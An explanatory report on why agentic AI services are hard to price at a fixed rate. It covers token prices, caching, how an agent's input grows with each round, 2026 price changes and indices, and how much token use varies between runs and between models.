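# Why agentic AI services are hard to price: changing token costs and multi-year contracts

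## Tokens, agents and the companies that pay for them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a customer database and reading what they return. Businesses use agents to answer customer queries, write software and open bank accounts. Some build their own, but many buy the work from a software or IT services company (the agent provider), which pays a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to use its language model. The developer charges by the token, a small unit of text. Nobody knows exactly how many tokens a job will take until the agent has finished it, and the price of a token can change within months. A provider that wants to sell agent work at one price for three years therefore has to guess how many tokens the work will use and what they will cost.

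### What a token is and how to read its price

Software splits text into tokens before a language model reads it, and the model also writes its answer in tokens. Anthropic's price documentation, *Pricing*, gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. *How to avoid agentic sticker shock* (HFS Research, 2025) gives the examples of "cat", which is one token, and "fantastically", which is two or three. An average web page holds about 2,500 tokens, and a research paper can hold 125,000.

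Developers publish a list price for each model in dollars per million tokens, with separate prices for what the model reads (input) and what it writes (output). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's strongest generally available model. At those prices, 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, cost 0.8 cents to read and 4 cents to write. Input includes the user's question, the standing instructions, any attached documents and the results of every tool.

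Customers also pay for two other kinds of token, cached input and cache writes. Cached input is text that the model has recently read and can reuse without processing it again. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for it on Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal input price. Cache writes, which put text into the cache, typically cost a quarter more than ordinary input if the text is to stay there for five minutes, but reusing the text once saves more than that.

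Reasoning tokens are what the model writes while working towards its answer. OpenAI's customers cannot see them but pay for them as output, according to *Reasoning models*, the company's guide for software developers. The guide includes a sample usage record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. A customer with that usage would receive 162 tokens of answer, perhaps 120 words, and pay for about seven times as many tokens. A hard problem can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Most AI developers let customers choose how much effort the model puts in. OpenAI notes in its rate card for large customers that more effort does not change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens.

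To get the charge for a piece of work, one multiplies each kind of token by its own price and adds the results. Anthropic's documentation works through a one-hour coding session in which the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. At the prices of Fable 5.2, and leaving out the charge for filling the cache, that session would cost:

| | Nothing cached | 40,000 input tokens cached |
|---|---|---|
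| Input at $8 per million | $0.400 | $0.080 |
| Cached input at $0.20 per million | – | $0.008 |
| Output at $40 per million | $0.600 | $0.600 |
| One hour of running time | $0.080 | $0.080 |
| Total | $1.080 | $0.768 |

The second column's bill is 29% lower for the same work. Anthropic also negotiates discounts with high-volume customers, halves the price for many jobs that can wait, and adds 10% for processing that must stay in the United States. The effective price, which is what a customer pays per million tokens after discounts, caching and its choice of models, can therefore differ greatly from any list price. The choice of model matters most. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens on short prompts, an eightieth of the price of Fable 5.2, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*.

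### One request, many calls

A simple chatbot calls the model once to answer a question, while an agent calls it repeatedly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines the instructions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool request. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

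Every one of those calls costs money, and each normally includes the whole history of the job so far, so the input grows as the job goes on. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimates that handing a task to an agentic reasoning model costs the provider at least five times as much as a basic chatbot exchange. For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems and found that the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-round chat about code. Gartner's figure is a minimum cost for business tasks in general, while the second figure compares token counts for one demanding kind of work. Those tokens don't all cost the same, because much of what an agent rereads qualifies for the cheaper cached price.

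Agents also make the bill harder to predict. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) points out that with a single call to a model, a firm controls how much text it sends but has little control over how much the model writes back, and it learns the true cost only at the end. With an agent, the firm also loses much of its control over the input, because whatever the tools return becomes input for the next call. Bai and colleagues found that models predicted their own output tokens better than their input tokens, and that all of them underestimated the total.

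The customer also pays for failures. If a run (one attempt by an agent at one task) costs $1 and four runs in five succeed, each completed task costs $1.25 on average. This cost per successful task is the figure to compare with the value of the completed work.

### Who pays whom

The buyer, the business that wants the work done, pays the agent provider. The agent provider pays the model developer, often through a cloud company. Anthropic, for example, sells Fable 5.2 both directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

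Each of these payments can use a different unit. For example, eesel sells AI agents for customer service, and its plans start at $299 a month for 500 credits (*Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, 2026). A credit is a billing unit defined by the provider. Here, one credit covers one customer ticket or chat, including the cost of the model, so the buyer pays about 60 cents a ticket however many steps the agent takes.

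A provider that gets its Claude models from Anthropic through Amazon's marketplace is billed in "Claude Consumption Units" worth one cent each. Anthropic calculates the token charges in dollars, subtracts any negotiated discount, converts the result into these units and reports the number to Amazon every hour. Amazon then invoices the provider monthly. In such a chain, the buyer would pay per ticket and the provider per consumption unit, although the model usage behind both charges is measured in tokens.

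The contracts can also differ in length, which matters more than the difference in units. A buyer may sign for three years, while the price the provider pays for tokens may hold for only a few months. Google Cloud offered its Gemini 4 Argon model at a promotional price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until 30 November 2026, and both prices doubled the next day. In November, Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 a fifth below the model it replaced. A provider that had fixed its own prices in October based on its token costs at the time would have had higher costs than planned with Google's model and lower costs with Anthropic's. Google announced its increase in advance, so a careful provider could have allowed for it, but no price list extends three years ahead.

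### What a year of agent work costs

All of this comes down to one line of arithmetic:

**yearly cost = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token + other costs**

The price per token here is an average across the different kinds of token. In the coding session with caching, 65,000 tokens cost $0.688, or $10.58 per million. A firm that ran 10,000 such sessions in a year would use 650 million tokens and pay $6,880 for them, plus $800 for running time.

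Because the first three terms are multiplied together, a change in one can cancel or outweigh a change in another. If the price per token halves while agents use twice as many tokens on a task, the token bill stays the same. If the price falls by a third and token use triples, the bill doubles. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar 3* compares this with a drive from Berlin to Munich, where the price of petrol alone isn't enough to work out the cost of the trip.

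Models with the same list prices can still lead to different bills. Haiku 5.5 and Meta's small model, Muse Ember, cost the same per token of input and output on short prompts. But Willison reports that in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Haiku cost about 25 cents a task and Ember about 14 cents. Both were set to high effort and scored about the same. Some of the gap may come from Ember's lower prices for cached input and for longer prompts. The rest would have to come from differences in the number and mix of tokens each model used.

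The last term, other costs, can be the largest. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that tokens make up 20 to 25 percent of the costs that vary with use for a customer-service agent in banking. Human oversight makes up 70 to 75 percent, since staff have to check some of the agent's work. At those shares, doubling the token bill would raise the variable cost of a task by at most a quarter. In code generation, by contrast, McKinsey finds that token costs are significant. If agents become reliable enough to need less checking, tokens will make up a growing share of the remaining variable costs.

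Other costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the specialists who maintain the agent, depend little or not at all on the number of tasks. HFS Research adds monitoring and the storage of logs, which grow quickly when a firm records every step an agent takes. Developers also charge separately for some tools. Anthropic, for example, charges $10 per thousand web searches, plus the cost of the tokens needed to read the results.

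### Why software could have a fixed price

A fixed price is one that buyer and seller agree in advance and that stays the same whatever the work costs the seller. The contract term is how long the agreement binds them. Renewal is when the term ends and they sign again, which is usually the seller's first chance to change a fixed price. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the service. A provider that charges $1 a task and spends 40 cents on it has a gross margin of 60%. If its cost rises to 80 cents, the margin falls to 20%.

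For ordinary business software, that last calculation was fairly predictable. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) explains that once a company had built the product, serving one more user cost it very little. The company could therefore charge a yearly fee per user (a "seat") without measuring what each one did. Someone who used the software all day cost the seller hardly more than someone who logged in twice a year. A seller that fixed its price for three years might regret not asking for more, but it was unlikely to lose money just because a customer used the product heavily.

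Agent work carries no such assurance. Every extra task takes computing that somebody has to pay for, and Gupta notes that usage varies between customers by orders of magnitude. Providers also can't stock up while tokens are cheap, because tokens can't be stored. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) lists this among the features that set tokens apart from other digital goods, along with the fact that they can't be passed on and that producing each one takes processor time, memory bandwidth and energy. Some developers sell prepaid credit, but a balance in dollars buys fewer tokens if the price goes up.

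A provider that charges a fixed price may gain or lose, depending on how its costs change. HFS Research argued in 2025 that token prices would only fall, and told buyers to be careful about multi-year deals because they might lock in a price that soon looked expensive. Gartner expects the inference cost of an agentic workflow (the cost of running the models) to rise more than fivefold through 2028, which would hurt the provider instead. The two forecasts are compatible because HFS Research was writing about the price of a token, while Gartner was writing about that price multiplied by the number of tokens, which it expects to grow faster than the price falls.

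Providers can charge for agentic services in several ways. Under usage-based pricing, the buyer pays for each token, credit or agent action it uses. Tiered pricing gives the buyer a set allowance for a set fee, with a higher tier or an extra charge for anything beyond it. A flat fee stays the same however much the buyer uses. Under outcome-based pricing, the buyer pays only when an agreed result occurs. For example, the software company Intercom charges $0.99 for each customer query that its agent, Fin, resolves.

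In September 2026, Gupta examined the public price pages of the 50 companies on a *Forbes* list of leading AI firms. Of the 29 product lines with visible pricing, 16 were subscriptions with a usage allowance and only one was priced by outcome. Another 23 showed no pricing, and about half of those invited visitors to book a demonstration or contact a salesperson. Price pages rarely show negotiated contracts, which probably include most of the multi-year commitments.

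## How the price of a token changes

How fast token prices are falling depends on which of three prices one follows: the list price of the newest models, the effective price customers pay, or the price of a fixed level of capability, which is the price of the cheapest model available at a given time that can match an older one such as GPT-4. These prices didn't even move in the same direction in 2026, though people often quote a figure for one as if it applied to the others. OpenAI's and Anthropic's smallest models became 90% cheaper within months, while the price of OpenAI's best model rose. One index of effective prices more than doubled in the first half of the year, then fell by two-thirds by late November.

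### The price of a fixed level of capability

The research group Epoch AI published estimates of this price in 2025. It took the score that a well-known model had reached on a benchmark, found successively cheaper models that matched or beat it, and fitted a trend to their prices. GPT-4, for example, cost $37.50 per million tokens when it came out in March 2023. A year later Claude 3 Haiku matched its score on a set of PhD-level science questions for $0.50, and in December 2024 Phi 4 scored well above it for $0.12. Epoch's trend line for this series falls by a factor of 40 a year, though the first and last prices alone give a factor of about 27. Across six benchmarks and a range of starting scores, the price of the same capability fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year.

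The top of that range is doubtful. Epoch cautioned that the fastest drops had come in the last year of its data and might not persist. Some of the trends also cover very short periods. The trend for GPT-4o's score on the science questions rests on four models released within seven months, and converting seven months of price cuts into a yearly rate magnifies any sudden drop. The data are also old, ending in February 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites another popular figure, a 280-fold fall in two years, from Stanford's AI Index. This is probably not separate evidence, because its start and end prices ($20 and $0.07) also appear in Epoch's series for GPT-3.5.

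An agent provider gets this kind of saving only if its work stays the same and it keeps switching to cheaper models, testing each one first. Some customers do switch quickly. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that gives software developers access to many companies' models. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, 81% of the gateway's tokens in July 2026 went to models that weren't on it six months earlier. Many of those customers may have wanted a better model rather than a cheaper one, in which case they gave up some or all of the saving.

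*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a paper from March 2026, also looks at price trends but doesn't hold capability fixed. It combines the prices of 318 models on one day in March, Epoch's records of 3,237 models, and 62 dated prices from 2020 onwards. It divides the models into tiers by input price and estimates a half-life for each tier, which is the time the price takes to halve:

| Tier (input price per million tokens) | Half-life | Implied fall per year | Variation explained by the trend (R²) |
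|---|---|---|---|
| Economy (under $0.50) | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid ($0.50 to $5) | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship (over $5) | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

These rates are far slower than Epoch's, partly because the models in each tier kept getting better. They are also risky to rely on in a contract, because even in the mid tier the trend leaves more than two-thirds of the variation in prices unexplained (last column), and flagship prices hardly follow a trend at all.

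The paper also defines its tiers by price, so a model that drops below $5 no longer counts as a flagship, and the flagship price can never fall very far. Its examples of mid-tier models, GPT-4 at $30 and GPT-4 Turbo at $10, are both well above that tier's ceiling. The general finding that cheap models lose value faster than the best ones fits the changes in list prices in 2026, but the half-lives are rough.

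The pace of progress also varied. The paper's index of how much quality a dollar buys roughly quadrupled during 2024, then rose by only 3.5% over the following year.

### List prices in 2026

Willison records most of the year's changes in list prices. The table gives them in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

| Model line | Earlier price | Later price | Change in input price |
|---|---|---|---|
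| OpenAI Astra | $10 / $50 (GPT-6) | $8 / $40 (GPT-6.2, November) | −20% |
| OpenAI Sol | $5 / $30 (GPT-5.6, June) | $2 / $10 (GPT-6.2, November) | −60% |
| OpenAI Terra | $2.50 / $15 (GPT-5.6, June) | $1 / $5 (GPT-6.1, October) | −60% |
| OpenAI Luna | $1 / $6 (GPT-5.6, June) | $0.10 / $0.50 (GPT-6, by November) | −90% |
| Anthropic Haiku, short prompts | $1 / $5 (4.5, July) | $0.10 / $0.50 (5.5, by November) | −90% |
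| Google Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | $2 / $10 (November) | $4 / $20 (December) | +100% |

On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, so existing users paid less for the same model. Many of the other price cuts came with a new version, so customers had to change models to benefit. An agent provider that changes models has to check that its agents still work properly.

The best models have become more expensive, which comparing each model with its own predecessor doesn't show. In June, OpenAI's flagship was GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 for input and $30 for output. By November its best model was GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs 60% more for input and a third more for output, even after the 20% cut. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June at $10 and $50, while its Opus 5.5 now costs $4 and $20. Willison quotes the writer Drew Breunig as saying that before Fable, it hardly seemed worth software teams'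 time to work on efficiency, because a better model would soon arrive at the same price or less. Breunig says Fable cost so much that teams began to decide which work needed it.

Faisal (2026), in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*, reports that on 1 December Google doubled both models' prices for standard input and output, cached input, jobs that can wait and priority processing. Customers could not avoid the increase by moving work to a slower service, although two other models in the family, Neon and Hydrogen, kept their prices. In Faisal's example, a coding agent's call that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 5,000 cost $0.09 in November and $0.18 after the increase.

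Google had given notice of the increase, but paying customers of its developer service had access to Carbon for only three weeks before it took effect, which left very little time to test the model and price a service around it. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a guide for software developers, reports further increases, with some of Google's Flash prices due to double on 1 January 2027.

### Other ways in which the price can change

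Agents reread a lot of text, so the price of cached input can affect their cost more than the headline price does. On the day Fable 5 came out, Willison used about 58.7 million tokens, of which 57.6 million were cached input, at a cost of $82.92. The same tokens would cost about $31.80 on Fable 5.2, or 62% less. Anthropic's headline prices fell by only 20% between the two versions, but its price for cached input fell by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens. Most of that drop came with Fable 5.1 in September, when Anthropic cut the cached price by 75%, according to Park on the news site Forkast, and left the headline prices unchanged.

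Some models cost more per token when the prompt is long. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. Meta's Muse Ember triples in price above 200,000, and GPT-6 Luna costs twice as much for input and one and a half times as much for output above 272,000. These thresholds matter for agents because their prompts grow with every step. On Haiku, a prompt of 90,000 uncached tokens costs 0.9 cents to read and one of 110,000 costs 5.5 cents, so 22% more text costs six times as much. Puter notes that Gemini 4 Argon has one price at any length, whereas input on the older Gemini 3.1 Pro doubles in price above 200,000 tokens.

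A new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, can raise costs even if list prices stay the same. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same standard price as Sonnet 4.6, $3 and $15, but said the new model would turn the same text into about 30% more tokens. In Willison's tests, the English text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights went from 2,356 tokens to 3,341, an increase of 42%. The Spanish version grew by 33% and a large file of Python code by 27%, while the Chinese version hardly changed. Until the end of August, an introductory price of $2 and $10 more than offset the increase, so English text cost about 5% less to process than before. At the standard price, it costs 42% more. An agent provider with mostly English-speaking customers would therefore see a larger cost increase than one that works in Chinese, even though both pay the same list price.

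Developers can also attach conditions to a price. Meta charges $1.25 and $4.25 for Muse Spark 1.2, but only $0.10 and $0.20 if customers let it use their data to improve its products. Few agent providers could accept that condition for a client's confidential records.

### What customers actually pay

Effective prices are usually much lower than the list prices of the best models. Willison's day with Fable 5 averaged $1.41 per million tokens, compared with list prices of $10 and $50, because nearly all of the tokens were cached.

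Ramp, a corporate spending company, calculates an effective token price from what American businesses on its platform spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that this price fell by 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens. In an interview for *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026), Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian attributed the fall to developers cutting prices and customers switching to cheaper models, but did not say how much each contributed.

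Roytburg's figures limit how much of the price drop in August can be explained by customers moving from frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, to standard models. The frontier share of tokens fell from about 53% at the start of the month to 45% by September. Even if all other tokens had been free, that shift would have lowered the average price by only 15%. If frontier tokens cost five times as much as the rest, the reduction would have been about 10%. Over roughly the same weeks, the effective price fell by 38% at OpenAI, to $0.48, and by 22% at Anthropic, to $0.90. The shift therefore can't account for the whole drop, and the rest must have come from price cuts, more caching, and customers switching to cheaper models within each group. A similar estimate for the full fall since March isn't possible without that month's frontier share.

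By late October, Ramp's index had fallen to about $0.63, down 48% from a peak of $1.22 in late February, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). In September, Ramp had reported a slightly lower and later peak, so it may have revised the series or averaged it differently.

A broader measure is Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which tracks more than 300 models from many developers. It weights each model's price by how much customers use the model, and adjusts for the mix of input and output tokens. The index changes when developers change their prices, but it can also rise or fall while prices stay the same, because customers switch to more expensive or cheaper models or because models enter or leave the calculation.

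*Token烧不动了*, an article by 叶 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported in June that the index had more than doubled since December. According to Phillips, it peaked at $2.07 in late May and was down to $0.97 by 1 September. After a fairly stable autumn, it fell again, from $0.79 on 14 November to $0.65 a week later. A provider that had used the May figure as its expected token price would have overestimated the November price by a factor of about three. If it had used the December figure instead, the index would have risen far above its estimate by May, but the provider might not have paid more if it had kept using the same models at the same list prices.

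Between March and late May, Ramp's index fell while Silicon Data's was still rising. Ramp covers two developers and the companies that use its platform, whereas Silicon Data uses data from gateways where customers can easily switch between many models. Anyone who wants to tie a contract price to an index would first have to decide which of these groups the provider resembles. A third measure, from the research firm YipitData, shows effective prices falling by 39% in the second half of 2025 and by only 6% in early 2026.

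Averages like these are a poor guide to any one customer's costs. Vercel found that the cost per token on its gateway was falling, yet a quarter of the teams paid at least 20% more per token than before. These were mostly teams that had been paying less than average. An agent provider that starts on a very cheap model and later needs a better one could also end up paying more per token in the middle of a contract.

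Prices continued to fall in November. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the volume-weighted average price fell 39% that month. Paid token use grew 79%, so total spending still rose 8%.

### What pushes prices down and up

Competition explains many of the cuts. Kharazian told Phillips that billions of dollars of business spending can move from one developer to another when a new model comes out. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* describes an early example. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek then released its own reasoning model, R1, at $0.55. The paper concludes that the high price of reasoning had reflected OpenAI's market power rather than its costs, since nobody could have sold such a model for $0.55 if it were inherently expensive to run. That conclusion is a little too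 strong, because DeepSeek could have been selling at a loss or could have had a more efficient model. Either way, R1 gave customers a much cheaper option.

Open-weight models also push prices down. Their developers publish the model itself, so other companies can run it and compete to sell its tokens. In October the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10, a third less than its K3 model cost in July, and promised to publish the weights within two weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much.

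It is less clear how many businesses have switched. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models handled more than a third of all tokens in July, at about a seventh of the price of frontier models. Among Ramp's customers, only 3.6% used open-source or Chinese models. Vercel's customers are software developers who can change models easily, while Ramp's are businesses of every kind. For Ramp's customers, open models may matter mainly because they force OpenAI and Anthropic to charge less.

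Developers have also found ways to produce tokens more cheaply. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which cuts the computing required about 18-fold. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite some of the code that runs its models, and reported that this and related work reduced its serving costs by 20%. It announced Luna's 80% price cut at the same time. A 20% saving can't cover a cut that large, so OpenAI must have had other savings or accepted a lower margin.

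*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* goes further and attributes practically all of the past fall in costs to better software and model design, and none to cheaper chips. But its method counts any fall that the other factors don't explain as technical progress, so the estimate could include other things, such as thinner margins.

Rising chip costs are now putting upward pressure on token prices. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026), Phillips reports that token prices fell this year while the cost of renting AI chips rose, and EconoTimes found that rents rose again in November. A developer that pays more for an hour of computing and charges less for each token must either get more tokens out of that hour or earn less on each one. If efficiency stops improving and chips stay scarce, token prices could go back up.

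Scarcity and competition had opposite effects on how Anthropic priced Fable 5 over the summer. The company had planned to remove the model from its monthly subscriptions and charge for it by the token, because it worried about running out of computing capacity. After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic postponed the change more than once and, in July, dropped it for subscribers on its more expensive plans. Willison thinks Anthropic did this because nobody would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model when OpenAI offered its own.

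Those subscriptions are subsidised. In June, Willison was using about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of the two companies and paying each $100. Large companies can no longer buy such plans, so the same usage would cost them ten times as much even if the list price stayed the same. GitHub withdrew another subsidy on 1 June, when it began charging for its Copilot coding assistant by the token instead of by the request. 叶 reports that some users' monthly bills rose more than tenfold. An agent provider that built its service on subsidised access faces the same risk, and published prices are unlikely to show when the increase will come.

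### How far costs might fall by 2030

In March 2026, Gartner forecast that running a model with a trillion parameters would cost developers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, an average fall of at least 37% a year. Gartner expects the fall to come from better chips and data centres, better model design, fuller use of available hardware, chips built specially for running models, and, for some tasks, running models on the user's own device. It modelled costs for the newest chips and for the mix of old and new chips that developers actually have, and the mix was considerably more expensive.

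Gartner does not expect business customers to receive the whole saving. Its forecast covers what a developer spends to run a model of a given size, and the developer decides how much of any saving to pass on. Will Sommer, the Gartner analyst responsible, expects routine AI work to become almost free but computing power for advanced reasoning to stay scarce. Developers have little reason to cut the price of something they can't produce enough of. Price changes in 2026 partly fit this view. Prices for small models fell 90% within months, while those for the best models fell only 20%. But the 20% cuts came while chip rents were rising, so competition can bring prices down even when computing power is scarce.

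The forecast is also for a model of constant size. An agent provider whose customers expect the best available model in 2030 will probably be paying for a different model, which Gartner expects to use many more tokens per task.

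## How many tokens an agent uses on one task

The cost of a task depends on both the price of a token and the number of tokens the agent uses, and the number can vary as much as the price. An agent may use twice as many tokens on its second attempt at a task as on its first, and two models with the same list prices can differ in cost by a factor of two and a half. Much of this variation comes from how many rounds the agent takes, where a round is one call to the model and the tool use that follows it.

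### How the input builds up

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of context, which cover its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the customer's request. In each round the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500. The harness adds all 2,000 to the prompt and calls the model again. The first call therefore reads 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the twentieth 48,000. Over n rounds, the agent reads:

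**total input = 10,000 × n + 2,000 × n(n − 1) ÷ 2**

The first part is the starting context, which the harness sends n times. The second is the accumulated history, which grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. The model reads 580,000 tokens over twenty rounds and 1,960,000 over forty, so doubling the rounds takes 3.4 times as much input. It writes only 20,000 tokens in those forty rounds.

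Caching makes most of this rereading cheap. The table uses the launch prices of Gemini 4 Argon: $2 per million tokens for input, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output. It assumes each token costs the full input price the first time the model reads it and the cached price after that, with no fee for filling the cache.

| | 20 rounds | 40 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total input tokens | 580,000 | 1,960,000 | 10,900,000 |
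| New input | $0.096 | $0.176 | $0.416 |
| Cached input | $0.053 | $0.187 | $1.069 |
| Output | $0.100 | $0.200 | $0.500 |
| Total | $0.25 | $0.56 | $1.99 |
| Total without caching | $1.26 | $4.12 | $22.30 |

Since Google doubled its prices on 1 December, the same three runs cost about $0.50, $1.13 and $3.97.

Caching cuts the cost of twenty rounds by 80% and the cost of a hundred by 91%, but a hundred rounds still cost eight times as much as twenty, for five times as many rounds. Cached input rises from a fifth of the cost in the short run to more than half in the long one. The difference would be larger on a model that charges more for long prompts. With Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, the last 54 of the hundred rounds would be above the 100,000-token threshold at which the price rises fivefold.

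Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, give a formula for the average price of an input token when some of the input comes from the cache:

**average input price = full input price × (1 − h × (1 − k))**

Here h is the share of input that comes from the cache and k is the cached price as a fraction of the full price. In the twenty-round run, h is 92% and k is 5%, so the average price is about 26 cents per million tokens. It falls to 19 cents at forty rounds and 14 cents at a hundred, even though the task costs more with each added round. Part of a fall in effective prices can therefore come from agents taking more rounds, which doesn't save anyone money.

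Measured bills are broadly similar to the example. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) finds that cached input made up about half the cost of two coding agents, new input 14% and output the remaining 34 to 36%. Output costs much more per token than input, so it makes up 36% of the cost of the forty-round run, even though that run uses roughly 100 input tokens for each output token. Ali and colleagues, who work for the AI company Writer, cite about the same ratio for production agents, but they overstate input's share when they conclude that it accounts for nearly the whole bill.

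The ratio of input to output tokens can be even higher in everyday use. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) examined five weeks of agent use by 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains and found that the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. Output can still be a large part of the cost when a task needs a lot of reasoning and little reading. When Artificial Analysis ran its benchmark on Gemini 4 Argon, output and reasoning tokens accounted for 47% of the $2,407 cost, according to a breakdown that Willison reproduces.

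### Variation between tasks and between runs

The number of rounds can change from one attempt to the next. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the same task with the same settings took between 7 and 18 rounds. In the worked example, 7 rounds would cost 9 cents and 18 rounds would cost 22 cents.

Bai and colleagues measured this variation on a much larger scale in April 2026. They used 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports with tests that a correct fix must pass. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, attempted each problem four times in the same harness, for a total of 16,000 runs.

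According to the paper's abstract, one run can use as much as 30 times the tokens of another run at the same problem, but this is the most extreme case. A chart in the paper shows a typical difference of about a factor of two. This is the cost of the most expensive of four runs divided by that of the cheapest, calculated for each model and problem and then averaged over all 500 problems. Because four runs is a small sample, an agent provider that handles the same kind of request thousands of times should expect a wider range than a factor of two, even if its average cost is stable.

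Differences between problems were larger. The problem with the highest average token use took about seven million more tokens per run than the problem with the lowest. The problems that used the most tokens also varied most from one run to the next.

The paper's comparisons with chat overstate the difference in cost because they count a cached token the same as any other. The paper says an agent uses 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding question that the model answers in one go, and its abstract gives a round figure of 1,000 for both. The forty-round run above uses 1.98 million tokens, so a chat with a 1,200th of that would use 1,650. If 1,000 of those were input and 650 output, the chat would cost 0.85 cents at Argon's launch prices, and the agent would cost 66 times as much.

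Other kinds of work produce far smaller multiples. According to Anthropic figures cited by Ali and colleagues, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a group of agents working together uses about fifteen times as many. A multiple of chat is therefore of little use for setting a price unless one knows which chat and which agent were compared.

Using more tokens did not reliably improve results. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, accuracy fell in those with the most. In the costlier runs, the agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files, and each repeat added text for the model to reread in every later round.

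Capping spending at the level of the second-cheapest run could still reduce accuracy. Some runs probably cost more because the agent had already gone wrong, and stopping them earlier would save money without fixing the problem. Models that used more tokens were generally more accurate, though GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 did well at low cost and Kimi K2 had the highest cost and the lowest accuracy.

All eight models failed on the same 100 problems, and they generally used more tokens on those than on the 230 that all of them solved. GPT-5 used less than half a million more, while Kimi K2 used about two million more. According to the paper, this is likely because models can't reliably detect when a problem is beyond them, so they keep searching and retrying. If a buyer pays only for completed work, the provider bears the cost of these failed attempts.

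Experts' estimates of how long a task would take a human developer are only a rough guide to how much it will cost to have an agent do it. SWE-bench Verified includes such an estimate for each problem, and the Kendall's tau between these estimates and token use was 0.32, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. On about 7% of the problems that experts put at under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than on the average problem put at over an hour.

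The estimates are more useful for groups of tasks. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 492 problems from the same benchmark. Attempts at the 45 problems that experts considered hardest cost, on average, 2.2 to 2.8 times as much as attempts at the others, depending on the harness. A provider could reasonably charge more for a category of harder work, but the rating of a single task is a poor guide to its cost.

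### Differences between models

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list prices in September, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. According to the chart in Willison's post, both models scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's benchmark, but running it cost $5,324 with Astra and $13,129 with Fable. Fable cost more even though it charged less for cached input, $0.25 per million tokens compared with Astra's $1.

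Artificial Analysis (2026) explains much of the gap. At the highest effort setting, Astra wrote 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable wrote 78,000. At $50 per million tokens, that output cost $1.35 for Astra and $3.90 for Fable. The total cost per task was $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable, so output accounts for about $2.55 of the $4.37 difference. The rest must come from input and from filling the cache, which a model does more often when it takes more rounds.

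A model with lower list prices can cost more to use. In the same chart, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $8,708, 64% more than Astra, although its list prices of $4 and $20 are 60% lower. It did score five points higher. Argon cost $2,407 at its launch prices. At its new prices, the same tokens would cost $4,814, only about a tenth less than with Astra, whose list prices are two and a half times as high.

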